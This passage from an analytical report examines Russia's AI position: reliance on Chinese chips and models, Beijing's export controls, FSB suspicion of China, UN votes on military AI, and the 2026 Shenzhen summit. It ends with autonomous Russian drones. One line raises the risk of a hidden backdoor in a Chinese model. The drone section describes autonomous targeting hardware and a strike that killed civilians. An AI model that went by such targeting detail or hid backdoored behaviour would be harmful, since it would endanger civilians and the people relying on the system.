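### What Russia has received

Chips would matter most to Russia, but they are the area where cooperation with China has the fewest visible results. In his television interview in May, Gref spoke only of "hoping" to use Chinese chips for GigaChat, Reuters reported, which suggests that no order had been signed. There is no public evidence of a large delivery since then, though a supplier worried about American sanctions would have good reason to keep one quiet.

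Gref asked in a year when Huawei's chips were in short supply. Tom's Hardware reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had alone committed $5.6 billion to orders for the 950PR, one of the Huawei chips that Sber most likely wants. That is more than Sber planned to spend on all its AI work in 2026. Huawei aimed to make 750,000 of these chips during the year, but its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. It has to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, and each extra pass adds errors, which cause many of the chips to fail.

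Chinese models have reached Russia without any of these difficulties. Yandex and T-Bank built on Alibaba's Qwen, and in 2025 the classified-ads company Avito published models it had adapted from Qwen. A language model handles text in short pieces called tokens, and Qwen's vocabulary, made mainly for Chinese and English, splits Russian words into many of them. Developers usually start by replacing part of the vocabulary with Russian tokens, which makes the model faster and cheaper to run because it produces fewer tokens for the same sentence. They then continue the training on Russian text and finish with examples of the tasks they care about.

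Ordinary Russians also use Chinese AI. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had about 43% of the Russian market for AI chatbots, one of its highest shares outside China. Diplomacy explains little of this success, because DeepSeek's chatbot is free and American companies don't officially offer competing ones in Russia. Alibaba and DeepSeek also publish their models for everyone, so Russian companies have the same right to use them as companies elsewhere.

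In May 2026, during Putin's visit, Skoltech, a technical university near Moscow, agreed with Qingdao University of Science and Technology to set up a joint laboratory of AI for industry (Skoltech, 2026). The laboratory has not had time to produce much. In July, Vedyakhin said that work with China had moved on to concrete projects in three areas: dual-degree courses for AI engineers, common approaches to standards, and technology for cybersecurity and smart cities (AI Alliance, *Russia Identifies Three Key Areas of Cooperation with China on AI*, 2026). These projects are reasonable, but none of them gives Russia chips or teaches its engineers how Chinese laboratories train their best models.

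Specialists from China were among more than 30 foreign speakers at Sber's conference in November 2026, but the showpieces were not Chinese. In the main demonstration of AI agents doing business, a Russian fertiliser company's agent bought 100 tons of a chemical from an Indian firm's agent, according to *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet* (Chugueva, 2026), a report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua.

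### Who supplies whom

In AI, Russia needs China more than China needs Russia, and it has less say over the terms. Almost everything flows from China to Russia. Zhang Zhehao of the Shenzhen Artificial Intelligence Industry Association told a forum in Kazan in August that the two countries complement each other, since China knows how to apply AI and Russia has a deep tradition in basic science, algorithms and mathematics (Sputnik's Chinese service). Russia does have that tradition in mathematics, but China no longer lacks mathematicians, and it can hire Russian ones without an agreement with Moscow.

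Outside AI the exchange is less lopsided. Russia sells China oil, gas and coal, and Rosatom is building reactors at China's Tianwan and Xudabao nuclear plants. Russia's army also has recent experience of a large war, which China's lacks. Military help goes both ways, though. Euromaidan Press' *Beijing endorses Moscow’s ‘root causes’ framing on Ukraine in Putin-Xi joint statement* (2026) repeated a Reuters report that the Chinese military had secretly trained about 200 Russian soldiers in late 2025, some of whom went back to fight in Ukraine.

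Ukraine's foreign intelligence service has said that China supplies machine tools, special chemicals, gunpowder and components to Russian arms makers, and that it had confirmed data on 20 factories (Council on Foreign Relations (2025)). It also said that 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones were Chinese. Ukraine has an interest in embarrassing Beijing, but independent examinations of drone wreckage also find many Chinese parts. Russia would have trouble fighting at its present scale without these supplies, while China could replace Russian oil, though at a higher price and with more risk at sea.

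### Who could do without the other

Trade between Russia and China came to about $228 billion in 2025, according to Chinese figures reported by Fortune (2026). That was about a third of Russia's foreign trade in goods, which is roughly $700 billion a year, but only 3.6% of China's, which is about $6.35 trillion. If this trade stopped suddenly, Russia would face a national emergency, while most Chinese exporters would suffer only a temporary loss.

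Russia matters more to China in energy than total trade suggests. China takes about half of Russia's crude oil exports, and Russia provides about a fifth of China's crude imports, much of it by pipeline or across the Sea of Japan, where hostile navies cannot easily stop it. The war in Iran made this supply more valuable in 2026. Russian oil exports to China rose by 35% in the first quarter, according to a Kremlin aide cited by Fortune. Total trade between the two countries passed $185 billion in the first eight months of the year, up 28.4% from a year before, according to Chinese embassy figures reported by China Daily. At that pace it would reach about $278 billion for the full year.

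Russia and China depend on each other, and in a Middle Eastern crisis Russia matters to China more than the 3.6% figure suggests. But Russia needs to sell oil every month, and it lost its best buyers after 2022. It cannot use its oil to pressure China into supplying AI chips without risking the income that pays for the war.

### Who sets the terms

Russia has wanted a second large gas pipeline to China, Power of Siberia 2, for well over a decade. The 2,600-kilometre pipeline would double Russia's gas exports to China, partly replacing the European market that Moscow lost. The two sides signed a memorandum in September 2025, and Putin went to Beijing in May 2026 hoping for a contract but left without one. *No change in course*, an analysis for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw (Bogusz and Rodkiewicz, 2026), lists a five-year extension of the 2001 friendship treaty and dozens of sectoral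 and business agreements among the results of the visit. The Financial Times had reported in 2024 that Beijing wanted to pay close to Russia's subsidised domestic price and to commit to only a small part of the pipeline's capacity. Lozinskaya (2026), of the Asia Society, an American institute, thinks China is in no hurry and is reluctant to deepen the two countries' dependence on each other, even though the war in Iran has put its energy supply under pressure.

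Prices for sensitive goods also suggest that Russia is the weaker partner. Economists at the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that between 2021 and 2024, Chinese exporters raised prices for goods under Western export controls by an average of 87% for Russian buyers and 9% for other buyers. Some of the Russian increase covers risk and longer routes, and some is probably profit from a customer with few alternatives. By contrast, Russia bought AI servers from India in 2024 at close to the normal price.

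Moscow has accepted Chinese leadership in AI diplomacy in writing. *Putin and Xi Plan for Co(de)dependence*, From Cyberia's newsletter analysis of the May 2026 statement, points out that Russia welcomed China's initiative for a world AI organisation, while the statement mentions no comparable Russian initiative. Two years earlier, each side had welcomed the other's ideas.

China has not been able to dictate Russian policy, however. The Financial Times reported that Xi told Trump in May 2026 that Putin might come to regret invading Ukraine, but the Chinese foreign ministry called the report fabricated. If Xi did say it, he has not persuaded Putin to stop. Russia decides for itself when to go to war and when to make nuclear threats, and China has to live with the results. Russia is the junior partner in its trade with China, and even more so in AI, but that is a poor predictor of what Moscow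 will do in a crisis.

### What Beijing withholds, and why

China began restricting technology exports to Russia in the first year of the war. In December 2022 Kommersant reported that Beijing had banned exports of Loongson processors, a domestic alternative to Intel's, to Russia and other countries because the Chinese military uses them. At about the same time, according to the Russian press, Huawei closed the unit that sold equipment to Russian companies.

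The shortage of Chinese accelerators only partly explains why Sber has to wait. Five per cent of Huawei's planned output of the 950PR would be 37,500 chips. By Huawei's own specifications, each does about half as many 8-bit calculations per second as an H100, so together they would equal nearly 19,000 H100s. That is almost twice the compute that public records show Russia to have. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for running models rather than training them, and running models is what Putin's adoption plans require. Beijing could therefore transform Russian AI with only a modest loss to its own. That it instead leaves Russia waiting behind ByteDance suggests that it places limited value on the partnership.

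The other reason is fear of the United States. Washington can impose secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies and banks for dealing with a country under sanctions, usually by cutting them off from the dollar. In December 2023 the Biden administration threatened to impose them on banks that handled payments for Russia's war industry. Chinese banks began refusing Russian payments, and in March 2024 China's exports to Russia were about 16% lower than a year earlier. Trade later recovered through small regional banks and middlemen. The episode showed that threatening a few Chinese banks could affect Russia faster than years of controls on Russia itself. Chinese banks remained just as cautious after Putin and Xi condemned secondary sanctions in their 2026 statement.

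Since the summer of 2026 Beijing has also been moving to control its AI models, the part of Chinese AI that Russia gets most easily. In July officials discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, as well as tougher penalties for AI theft, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Anthropic's Mythos model had made officials more worried about how others could use advanced AI. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters.

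According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account linked to Chinese state television said the proposed controls would apply when a company transfers the technology itself or installs it on servers abroad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and paid online connections. This is the reverse of what would suit Russia, because the online service, which is vulnerable to Putin's "button", would stay available, while the safer downloaded model would need Beijing's approval. Downloads continue for now, since DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, have completed the registration for releasing models openly. But the government could refuse registration, and nothing suggests that Russia would get an exemption.

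Russian reactions have been calm, and partly self-interested. The government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), said in a headline that restricting access to foreign models would speed up the development of Russian ones. Vedyakhin argued in Shanghai that the trend showed that the AI Alliance's members were right to train their own models from scratch. He chairs the Alliance's supervisory board, and Sber would gain customers if Qwen became unavailable. The technology site rb.ru (2026) asked Cloud.ru, Selectel, Avito, MTS and the video platform Rutube about the trend, and concluded that large Russian technology companies saw no reason to panic. They are probably right for the next year or two, because models already on Russian servers will keep working.

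Russia's reliance on Chinese models also exposes it to setbacks that China cannot control. In November, BFM.ru (2026), a Russian business broadcaster, relayed a Reuters report that Chinese models were improving more slowly, partly because of tighter American chip controls and partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at stopping distillation, the training of one model on the answers of a stronger one. Russian businesses that use Chinese models told BFM.ru that the slowdown was not critical. Still, a Western bloc that holds back Chinese laboratories also holds back Russian products built on their work, even if it takes no new measures against Russia.

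### Friends who spy on each other

Moscow publicly denies that it has become dependent on China. Asked about it on Russian television in March 2023, Putin said only envious people talked that way. Officials from both countries speak of an equal partnership with no leader and no follower.

Russia's security service, the FSB, has been less relaxed about China. In June 2025 the New York Times described an eight-page internal document from the FSB's counterintelligence branch, which a hacking group had obtained. Six Western intelligence agencies that the newspaper consulted judged it authentic. It is undated, but the newspaper placed it in late 2023 or early 2024. The document calls China "the enemy" and warns that Chinese intelligence is trying to recruit Russian officials, scientists and pilots, is studying the war in Ukraine to learn about Western weapons, and is using mining companies and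 universities as cover in the Arctic. Three days before the invasion of Ukraine, the FSB had approved a counterintelligence programme against China called Entente-4. The name is unrelated to Amodei's entente and was apparently a joke about Moscow's friendship with Beijing.

In the document, the FSB ordered officers to collect information about users of the Chinese messaging app WeChat and to hack the phones of suspected targets. An agency that sees WeChat as a way in for spies is unlikely to welcome a Chinese language model in a ministry, where it would process far more information. The FSB also told officers to treat China as a threat without ever saying so, and to get approval at the highest level before doing anything that might upset Beijing.

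The suspicion has a basis. Later that month the New York Times reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had repeatedly broken into Russian companies and agencies since the invasion. According to TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, one group posed as a large Russian engineering company in 2023 to get information on nuclear submarines. TeamT5 has its own reasons to watch China closely, but Russian cybersecurity companies have described similar attacks.

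The mistrust limits what the two governments can build together. From Cyberia predicts that Russian security officials will resist Chinese software in industry and that Chinese officials will resist Russian code. It adds that Russia's replacements for Western software mostly rest on open-source code by Western or international teams. Synchronising technology stacks, the Irkutsk council's declared purpose, would mean each country opening its systems to the other's engineers, and the FSB is responsible for preventing that kind of access to Russian systems.

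### What each source of AI would cost

Moscow can rely on Chinese AI, rely on Western AI, or accept weaker AI of its own. Chinese models are the easiest choice at first because they are free to download, close to the best in the world, and simpler to adapt than to replace. The risks come later. If China stopped publishing models, Russia would fall behind over months and years. If China stopped supplying accelerators, those already in Russia would keep running without Beijing's approval until they broke, but Russia could not get spare parts or newer chips. Hidden behaviour in a Chinese model is the hardest risk to assess, since the FSB could search for a backdoor for years without being sure that none exists.

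Western AI would be the best available, but depending on it would be the most politically difficult choice for Russia. Russian companies could use Western open-weight models such as those OpenAI published in 2025, and some do. To get the frontier models and the chips behind them, Moscow would need the United States and Europe to lift their sanctions, and they would want concessions on Ukraine that Putin has refused for years. He would then have to trust companies that left Russia in 2022. If a Western AI bloc formed, it could withdraw Russia's access whenever the two sides quarrelled.

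Russian AI is more expensive and less capable than its rivals. When Vedyakhin offered Russian-style "sovereign AI" to poorer countries in June 2026, he told Reuters it would at first be "slower and not as smart" as Anthropic's models or DeepSeek's (Euronext). GigaChat 4, which Sber unveiled in November, can take in up to 2,500 pages of text at once, Chugueva reported. Google had offered a model with that capacity in early 2024.

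Under the strategy, officials expect AI to add up to 11.2 trillion roubles to Russian output by 2030. If weaker models reduced that gain by a tenth, the loss would be roughly 1.1 trillion roubles, about three times what Sber planned to spend on AI in 2026. The real loss would probably be smaller because the official figure is optimistic. Most of it would fall on private companies whose competitors abroad use better tools.

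Russia is combining these options. Sber trains its own models for the state, private firms adapt Qwen, and the public uses DeepSeek. This is sensible because a Chinese cut-off would hurt businesses without paralysing ministries, and one Russian team keeps the skill of training large models. It does not solve the hardware problem, because Sber's GigaChat also runs on chips that Russia cannot make, and nearly all the remaining routes for buying them pass through China. Beijing can restrict those routes whenever it values an agreement with Washington more than Russian goodwill.

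## Russian diplomacy on AI, from UN votes to the Shenzhen summit

Diplomacy is one of the few fields in which Russia still meets the United States and China as a formal equal. It needs no compute, and although Beijing can close the routes by which Russia gets chips, it cannot take away Russia's permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Against a Western AI bloc, Russia can try to persuade other countries to reject the bloc's rules on exports, testing and military use, so that those rules apply only to the bloc's members. It can also ask to take part wherever governments write rules meant for all countries.

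### Votes at the General Assembly

UN General Assembly resolutions are not binding, but the votes show which governments would support a treaty and which would resist one. Since 2023 the Assembly has voted on military AI in general, on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, and on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Voting against with Russia |
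|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea |
| December 2024 | Military AI | 159 | 2 | 5 | North Korea |
| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, United States |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | United States and several other nuclear powers, among others |

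Russia is the only country that voted against all five resolutions, although they called for little. The 2023 resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, and the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons arranged informal talks in New York.

Russia is less isolated than the table suggests. When the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on autonomous weapons in 2024, the 13 states that abstained included China, Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic countries. Governments that fear a Russian attack are also reluctant to limit weapons they may need to stop one. In 2025 the United States, which had voted for the earlier resolutions on autonomous weapons, voted against. This put the likely leader of any Western AI bloc on Russia's side of the vote, though Moscow had offered Washington nothing in return.

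The resolution on nuclear command called on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control that decision. Russia has no such agreement with the United States or China.

On civilian AI, Russia has been much more cooperative. It let the UN General Assembly adopt an American resolution on safe AI without a vote in March 2024, and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries with AI in July. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed, again without a vote, to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on governing it. When the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026, by 117 votes to two, Russia voted in favour and the United States voted against.

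### Why Moscow votes no

Russia has defended its votes on weapons in speeches and written submissions to the UN. It argues that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, so a new treaty is unnecessary. It accepts that people should keep control over weapons, but says each state should decide how. It also says that highly automated weapons can be more accurate than human operators and so kill fewer civilians.

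The last claim is plausible, since software does not panic or get tired, but Russia has not published tests to support it. The war in Ukraine gives little support to either side of the argument. A UN commission of inquiry found in 2025 that Russian drone operators had deliberately hunted civilians in Kherson, so neither human control nor accuracy protected those civilians.

Moscow's other main argument is that the subject should stay with a group of experts in Geneva that works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps. The group includes the main military powers, and Russia says that a ban without them would achieve little. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines gives this argument some support. Its sponsors left the same Geneva forum and wrote the treaty without Russia, China or the United States. It greatly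 reduced the use of mines for two decades, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave it because Russia was still outside it and had become more dangerous.

The Geneva group also decides by consensus, so any member can block its work. In March 2022, two weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to approve the agenda of a session, and delegates had to continue informally. The power to block does not fully explain Russia's choice of forums, since it also has a veto in the Security Council. When Britain called the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, the Russian representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned whether the Council should discuss the subject at all and said he preferred several years of expert talks in specialised forums. Moscow seems to want forums that are slow as well as forums it can block, which makes sense because its army is fielding these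 weapons now.

### Summits without Russia

Western governments started a separate series of AI meetings and mostly left Russia out. In November 2023 Britain invited China, but not Russia, to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Russia was also missing from the follow-up meetings in Seoul and Paris. Because of the war in Ukraine, the Dutch and South Korean governments did not invite Russia to the summits on military AI they ran in 2023 and 2024. They then sponsored the 2024 UN resolution on military AI that only Russia and North Korea opposed. Russia objects in general to limited-membership gatherings that claim to speak for the world.

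Russia's absence from the earlier AI summits has limited its contacts more than its influence over law. Thirty countries, including Ukraine, nominated advisers to the first International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risks chaired by Yoshua Bengio, but Russia was not among them. Its officials are also outside the network in which governments' AI safety institutes compare methods of testing models. The summits have produced no binding rules, though, and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration of February 2025. Russia was able to take part in the next summit, held in India a year later, and joined nearly 90 countries and organisations in endorsing the final text.

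### BRICS and the AI alliance

India's invitation is typical of Russia's AI diplomacy, most of which is with non-Western countries. BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies, began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, and now also includes South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. In Beijing in May 2026, Putin said that Russia and China were strengthening cooperation at the UN, BRICS and the G20, according to the Russian foreign ministry (MFA, 2026).

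China moved first in BRICS too, when Xi announced an AI study group in August 2023. Putin followed in December 2024 at Sber's conference (Kremlin, *AI Journey international conference*, 2024), where he announced a network linking national AI associations from BRICS and other countries. The associations were to do joint research, discuss regulation and open their markets to one another's products. In July 2025, BRICS leaders meeting in Rio de Janeiro issued a statement on AI governance that gave the UN the central role, as Russia prefers.

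By May 2026 Putin was speaking of an international AI alliance, which he described in Astana as a union of scientists, academics and businesses from several countries, RT reported in *Putin announces international AI alliance* (2026). He proposed a high-level meeting in Russia in 2027 on developing sovereign models, connecting computing and energy infrastructure across borders, and adapting AI to local needs. He claimed that Russia was one of the few countries able to develop its own AI systems, which is fair, and to finance large projects.

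Russia made a more modest version of the offer to a UN panel on technology for development in November 2025, in a speech by the head of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (Russian Federation, 2025). He said his university had won the humanoid robots' football world championship in 2021 and had then turned a team from Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi from a newcomer into one of the leading sides within a year. "We helped Khalifa University – we can help you too," he told developing countries. He also said that human oversight must remain an integral part of AI and that people should make the final decisions, though Russia will not accept this as a rule for weapons.

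Russia can offer teaching, since it has good universities and teaching needs few chips. Computing infrastructure would be harder to provide because Russia is short of accelerators itself, while China gives its models away and Washington offers access to better ones. Putin's alliance could still give Sber and Yandex some foreign customers, and its members could support one another at the UN.

BRICS is not much use as a counter-bloc, because its members also deal with the West. India and the United Arab Emirates, both members, signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration. Neither government seems to see a conflict. They can accept Russian training and Chinese models and still want American chips, which are scarcer.

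In September, at the Eastern Economic Forum in Vladivostok, Putin welcomed China's initiative to pool the world's efforts on AI and prevent its risks, RIA Novosti reported. He also said that countries should combine technological sovereignty with international cooperation, according to the legal news agency RAPSI. Russia has its own initiative, with a meeting planned for 2027, but China's already has an organisation.

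### The Shenzhen summit

On 19 November 2026 Xi hosted Putin and Trump in Shenzhen during a summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. It was the first three-way meeting between the leaders of China, Russia and the United States. As the talks opened, Al-Monitor's *Xi, Trump and Putin begin unprecedented summit in China* (2026) reported that analysts expected more symbolism than breakthroughs and that the three governments had described the agenda differently. The meeting lasted 90 minutes, according to DeCamp's *Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines* (2026).

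The joint declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), is only about 220 words long. The three leaders commit in general terms to strategic stability and say they will reform the UN so that it responds better to global challenges. They plan to increase the supply of refined petroleum products and agree that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. They also reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and they promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

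The declaration does not mention AI, chips or technology in general. The leaders may still have discussed AI, since the declaration also omits Ukraine, which Putin said they had discussed. But agreed texts often include an uncontroversial sentence on a subject where the parties are close. The leaders could have included one on human control of nuclear launches, which Washington and Beijing had already agreed on in Lima. Either nobody proposed extending that agreement to Russia or somebody objected.

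The clause on the International Criminal Court benefits Putin personally. The court issued a warrant for his arrest in March 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children, and he has avoided some foreign trips since. The three countries agreed on the clause easily because none of them belongs to the court, and the United States has sanctioned several of its officials.

The nuclear clause is harder to assess. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first used its opening words in 1985. All five permanent members of the Security Council repeated them in January 2022 in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), which also promised "constructive dialogue with mutual respect". Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. The Shenzhen text sets no date, level or agenda for the new dialogue. A three-way dialogue would still be new if it takes place. China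 had long refused to join the United States and Russia in nuclear arms talks because its arsenal was so much smaller, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

At the summit, Putin said Russia was ready to work with China and the United States on open trade, energy and food security, and, last on his list, stronger international cooperation in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (Xiong, 2026). Xi made four points about how major countries should get along, none of them about AI.

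The more important conversation about AI was probably between Trump and Xi, without Putin. They met separately that day, for the third time that year, and Al-Monitor reported that they were likely to discuss trade and perhaps common rules for AI. Trump also met Putin alone for about 40 minutes, and a Kremlin aide said they talked mostly about Ukraine. Three days before the summit, the Russian academic Alexei Maslov told Vesti that the three leaders were very likely to discuss AI. He cited China's constant talk about AI and US worries about its use in China's defence industry, but gave no reason involving Russia.

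### What Putin said afterwards

At his press conference that evening, Putin was upbeat about the meeting but cautious about its results. He said there had been "if not an agreement, then mutual understanding" on several key subjects, according to a transcript in the nationalist newspaper Zavtra. When a reporter first asked what the leaders had discussed, he listed UN reform, the spread of nuclear weapons, freedom of navigation and the criminal court. He did not mention AI, though he said there had been other subjects.

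He later said that AI creates both opportunities and threats and that the three leaders had discussed this, the parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported. In the rest of his answer, quoted by RT, he said everyone had broadly agreed to pay attention to "some areas" of AI use so that no security threats arise. He did not name the areas, and an agreement to pay attention does not commit anyone to act.

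At the same press conference, he claimed a global advantage in AI, by which he meant energy. Sputnik's Chinese service reported that he also listed hydropower and renewables. Given the day's other events, the claim looks like an argument for including Russia in international talks on AI. Russia, which lacks leading models and chips, can say that it has the electricity AI needs. But most customers for AI computing are in countries that can generate their own electricity, and Western companies could not legally put their best chips in a Russian data centre.

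Putin had taken a darker view of AI on 1 October, when he said that the world had yet to learn to live and work with it and that the development of technology was increasing the risk of universal annihilation (Vedomosti). At Sber's conference on 26 November he was more upbeat about cooperation and said that the use of AI, including in social services, had been a focus of the APEC summit (Prime). He also asked the audience to take the risks of AI into account (Lenta.ru) and insisted that nobody must ever use it against Russia's interests (Life.ru).

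### Governance without limits on weapons

Russia calls for global governance of AI but votes against almost every attempt to limit military AI. These positions are more consistent than they seem, because Moscow means something narrower by governance than most Western advocates do. It wants an arrangement among states, under the UN, in which each keeps full authority at home and none can use AI to dominate the others. A treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict Russia's own army, while an agreement barring foreign companies from switching off or secretly steering other countries' systems would restrain only others. Putin's complaint about a foreign monopoly on AI is a reason for such an agreement, but not for a weapons treaty.

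Russia used the same reasoning when it objected to the UN's Pact for the Future in September 2024. The pact included a Global Digital Compact, which later led to the UN's AI panel. Russia tried to add a paragraph saying that the UN must not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but the General Assembly voted 143 to seven not to consider it. Russia then distanced itself from the pact but later supported the panel.

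There is also a Soviet precedent. In 1946 Moscow rejected a US proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority whose inspectors could enter any country, with no veto over punishments. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspection and stop its bomb project while the Americans kept their bombs until the system was working. A country that is behind in a technology has reason to suspect that rules written at that point will prevent it from catching up.

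The argument is coherent, but it also protects what Russia already does. A ceiling on the computing power used to train a single model would constrain American and Chinese laboratories, while no Russian company is close to reaching it. If Moscow mainly feared another country's AI monopoly, it should be campaigning for such a ceiling. Putin did not ask for one in the remarks that Russian media reported from Shenzhen and from Sber's conference. He may no longer think that the largest models are decisive, or he may not want inspectors counting smuggled chips in Russian data centres. Moscow may also simply not have thought the idea through.

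His offer of joint governance also went to a government that had rejected the idea. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Washington and Moscow now both dislike binding rules, so they will not create many together.

### What diplomacy can yield

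The summit could still make an exclusive Western bloc less likely, mainly through its effect on America's allies. A bloc needs Washington to lead it against Beijing and Moscow, and it needs the allies to believe that Washington will keep doing so. In Shenzhen Trump called Putin his friend. Al-Monitor reported fears that Trump, Putin and Xi would divide the world into spheres of influence and decide Ukraine's future without Kyiv or Europe. Putin did little to calm those fears, saying that in today's conflicts, as at the Yalta conference of 1945, countries would have to accept realities, according to RIA Novosti. If Trump and Xi agree on AI rules between themselves, Dutch and Japanese companies will see less reason to give up sales in China for a common front.

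Meanwhile, American officials were still building such a front. The new licence requirements for chip shipments to Malaysia and four other countries took effect three days before the summit, and the San Francisco Declaration dates from the same month. The three leaders published nothing that affects either measure. Any weakening of the bloc at Shenzhen came mostly from Trump and Xi, who would have met without Putin.

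Russia owed its place at the table to its permanent seat on the Security Council, its oil and its nuclear warheads rather than to AI, and three of the declaration's four points match these assets. Stalin's place at Yalta similarly rested on the Red Army. The status this gives Putin helps him elsewhere, since leaders who might hesitate to join his 2027 AI meeting will have noticed that Trump and Xi agreed to meet him. Sputnik's *International Security Largely Depends on Russia, China, US* (2026) carried his claim to readers abroad. The claim is hard to reconcile with a joint declaration he had signed six months earlier. Reuters' *Russia, China in warning over return to law of the jungle* (2026) quotes that declaration, in which Russia and China condemned attempts by some countries to dominate global affairs. Smaller members of BRICS may wonder which of the two positions would apply to them.

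Russia's diplomacy will most likely bring it status on AI but little influence. Russia can slow the Geneva talks and vote against resolutions, but it cannot stop the United States and its partners from agreeing on export controls, and it has little leverage to change the terms. It also cannot stop Washington and Beijing from settling AI rules between themselves and inviting others to sign afterwards.

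The promised nuclear dialogue is the exception, because talks on nuclear risk make no sense without Russia. AI could naturally enter these talks through a joint promise to keep people in charge of launch decisions or a ban on cyberattacks against one another's command systems. The promise would be easier to get, since the United States and China have already made it, and Russia would be one of three authors instead of the target of a resolution that Mexico and others wrote. The ban would matter much more to Moscow because it would protect the weapons its status rests on, but it would be very hard to verify. Neither agreement would give Russia chips or a say in which models a Western bloc shares.

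## Battlefield AI, sabotage and influence operations

Russia also uses rougher methods than diplomacy. Its army flies drones in Ukraine that pick their own targets, Western governments blame its intelligence services for fires and explosions across Europe, and pro-Russian websites publish millions of articles a year that chatbots can pick up. Russia has directed nearly all of this at Ukraine and its supporters, so what it could do to an AI bloc is largely inference.

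### A drone that chooses its own target

In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that the V2U, a Russian attack drone then in use on the Sumy front in north-eastern Ukraine, could search for and select targets on its own (Hubina 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone carries up to 3 kilograms of explosive and flies 40 to 60 kilometres, while a petrol version flies more than 100 kilometres.

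Most drones need a radio link to a pilot and satellite navigation, and both armies jam these signals heavily. The V2U can fly without them. It compares camera images of the ground with pictures stored before take-off, measures its height with a laser, and searches the video for targets with a neural network called YOLOv5. The network processes each frame in a single pass, drawing boxes around objects and scoring each box against the categories it learned in training, which is fast enough for a pocket-sized computer. Anyone can download YOLOv5, and its common small version has about 7 million parameters, against 702 billion in Sber's GigaChat Ultra Preview. A developer can train it on one graphics card, so Russia's shortage of compute hardly matters here.

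The V2U drone's computer is a Jetson Orin, a module costing several hundred dollars that the American company Nvidia designed for robots. It is mounted on a board from the Chinese firm Leetop. (Ukrainian intelligence called the board an A203, while Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) calls it an A603.) The motors, batteries and laser sensor are Chinese. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examined data on 705 AI-related components from Russian unmanned systems. American companies accounted for more than half of them, including 57% of the processors, and Chinese companies for less than 9%.

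Like servers, these small modules reach Russia through grey imports, but they are much harder to stop. In August 2026 Ukrainian specialists found one in a new cruise missile, according to Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026). It was marked as made in March 2025, three years after the controls began. Nvidia says it does not sell the modules in Russia and cannot track every resale.

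Nobody outside Russia has published a hit rate for the V2U, and most of the evidence comes from Ukrainians who examine wreckage and have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. CSIS reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. It infers that the drones may recognise one another by markings painted on their wings. If the account is right, cheap drones can coordinate without radio, and these ones either could not tell a civilian target from a military one or had no instruction to try. Calibre Defence, a British trade publication, considers it very achievable for such a system to recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, but expects a lot of nuance in how well it chooses targets overall.

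The early V2Us had a modem for the mobile phone network. Those that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had none, so there is no link to jam and no one can call the drone off.

On 6 July 2026 another experimental Russian drone killed three people in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Its operators sent it towards a petrol station, and for the last stretch it chose its own target using software trained to recognise propane tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. It failed to get around a building and exploded short of the tanks, a kind of miss that may be typical of the technology at this stage. Investigators inferred that the drone was autonomous because it had no control antennas and its Jetson module held unencrypted code listing the objects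 it was to attack.

### What modest AI can and cannot offset

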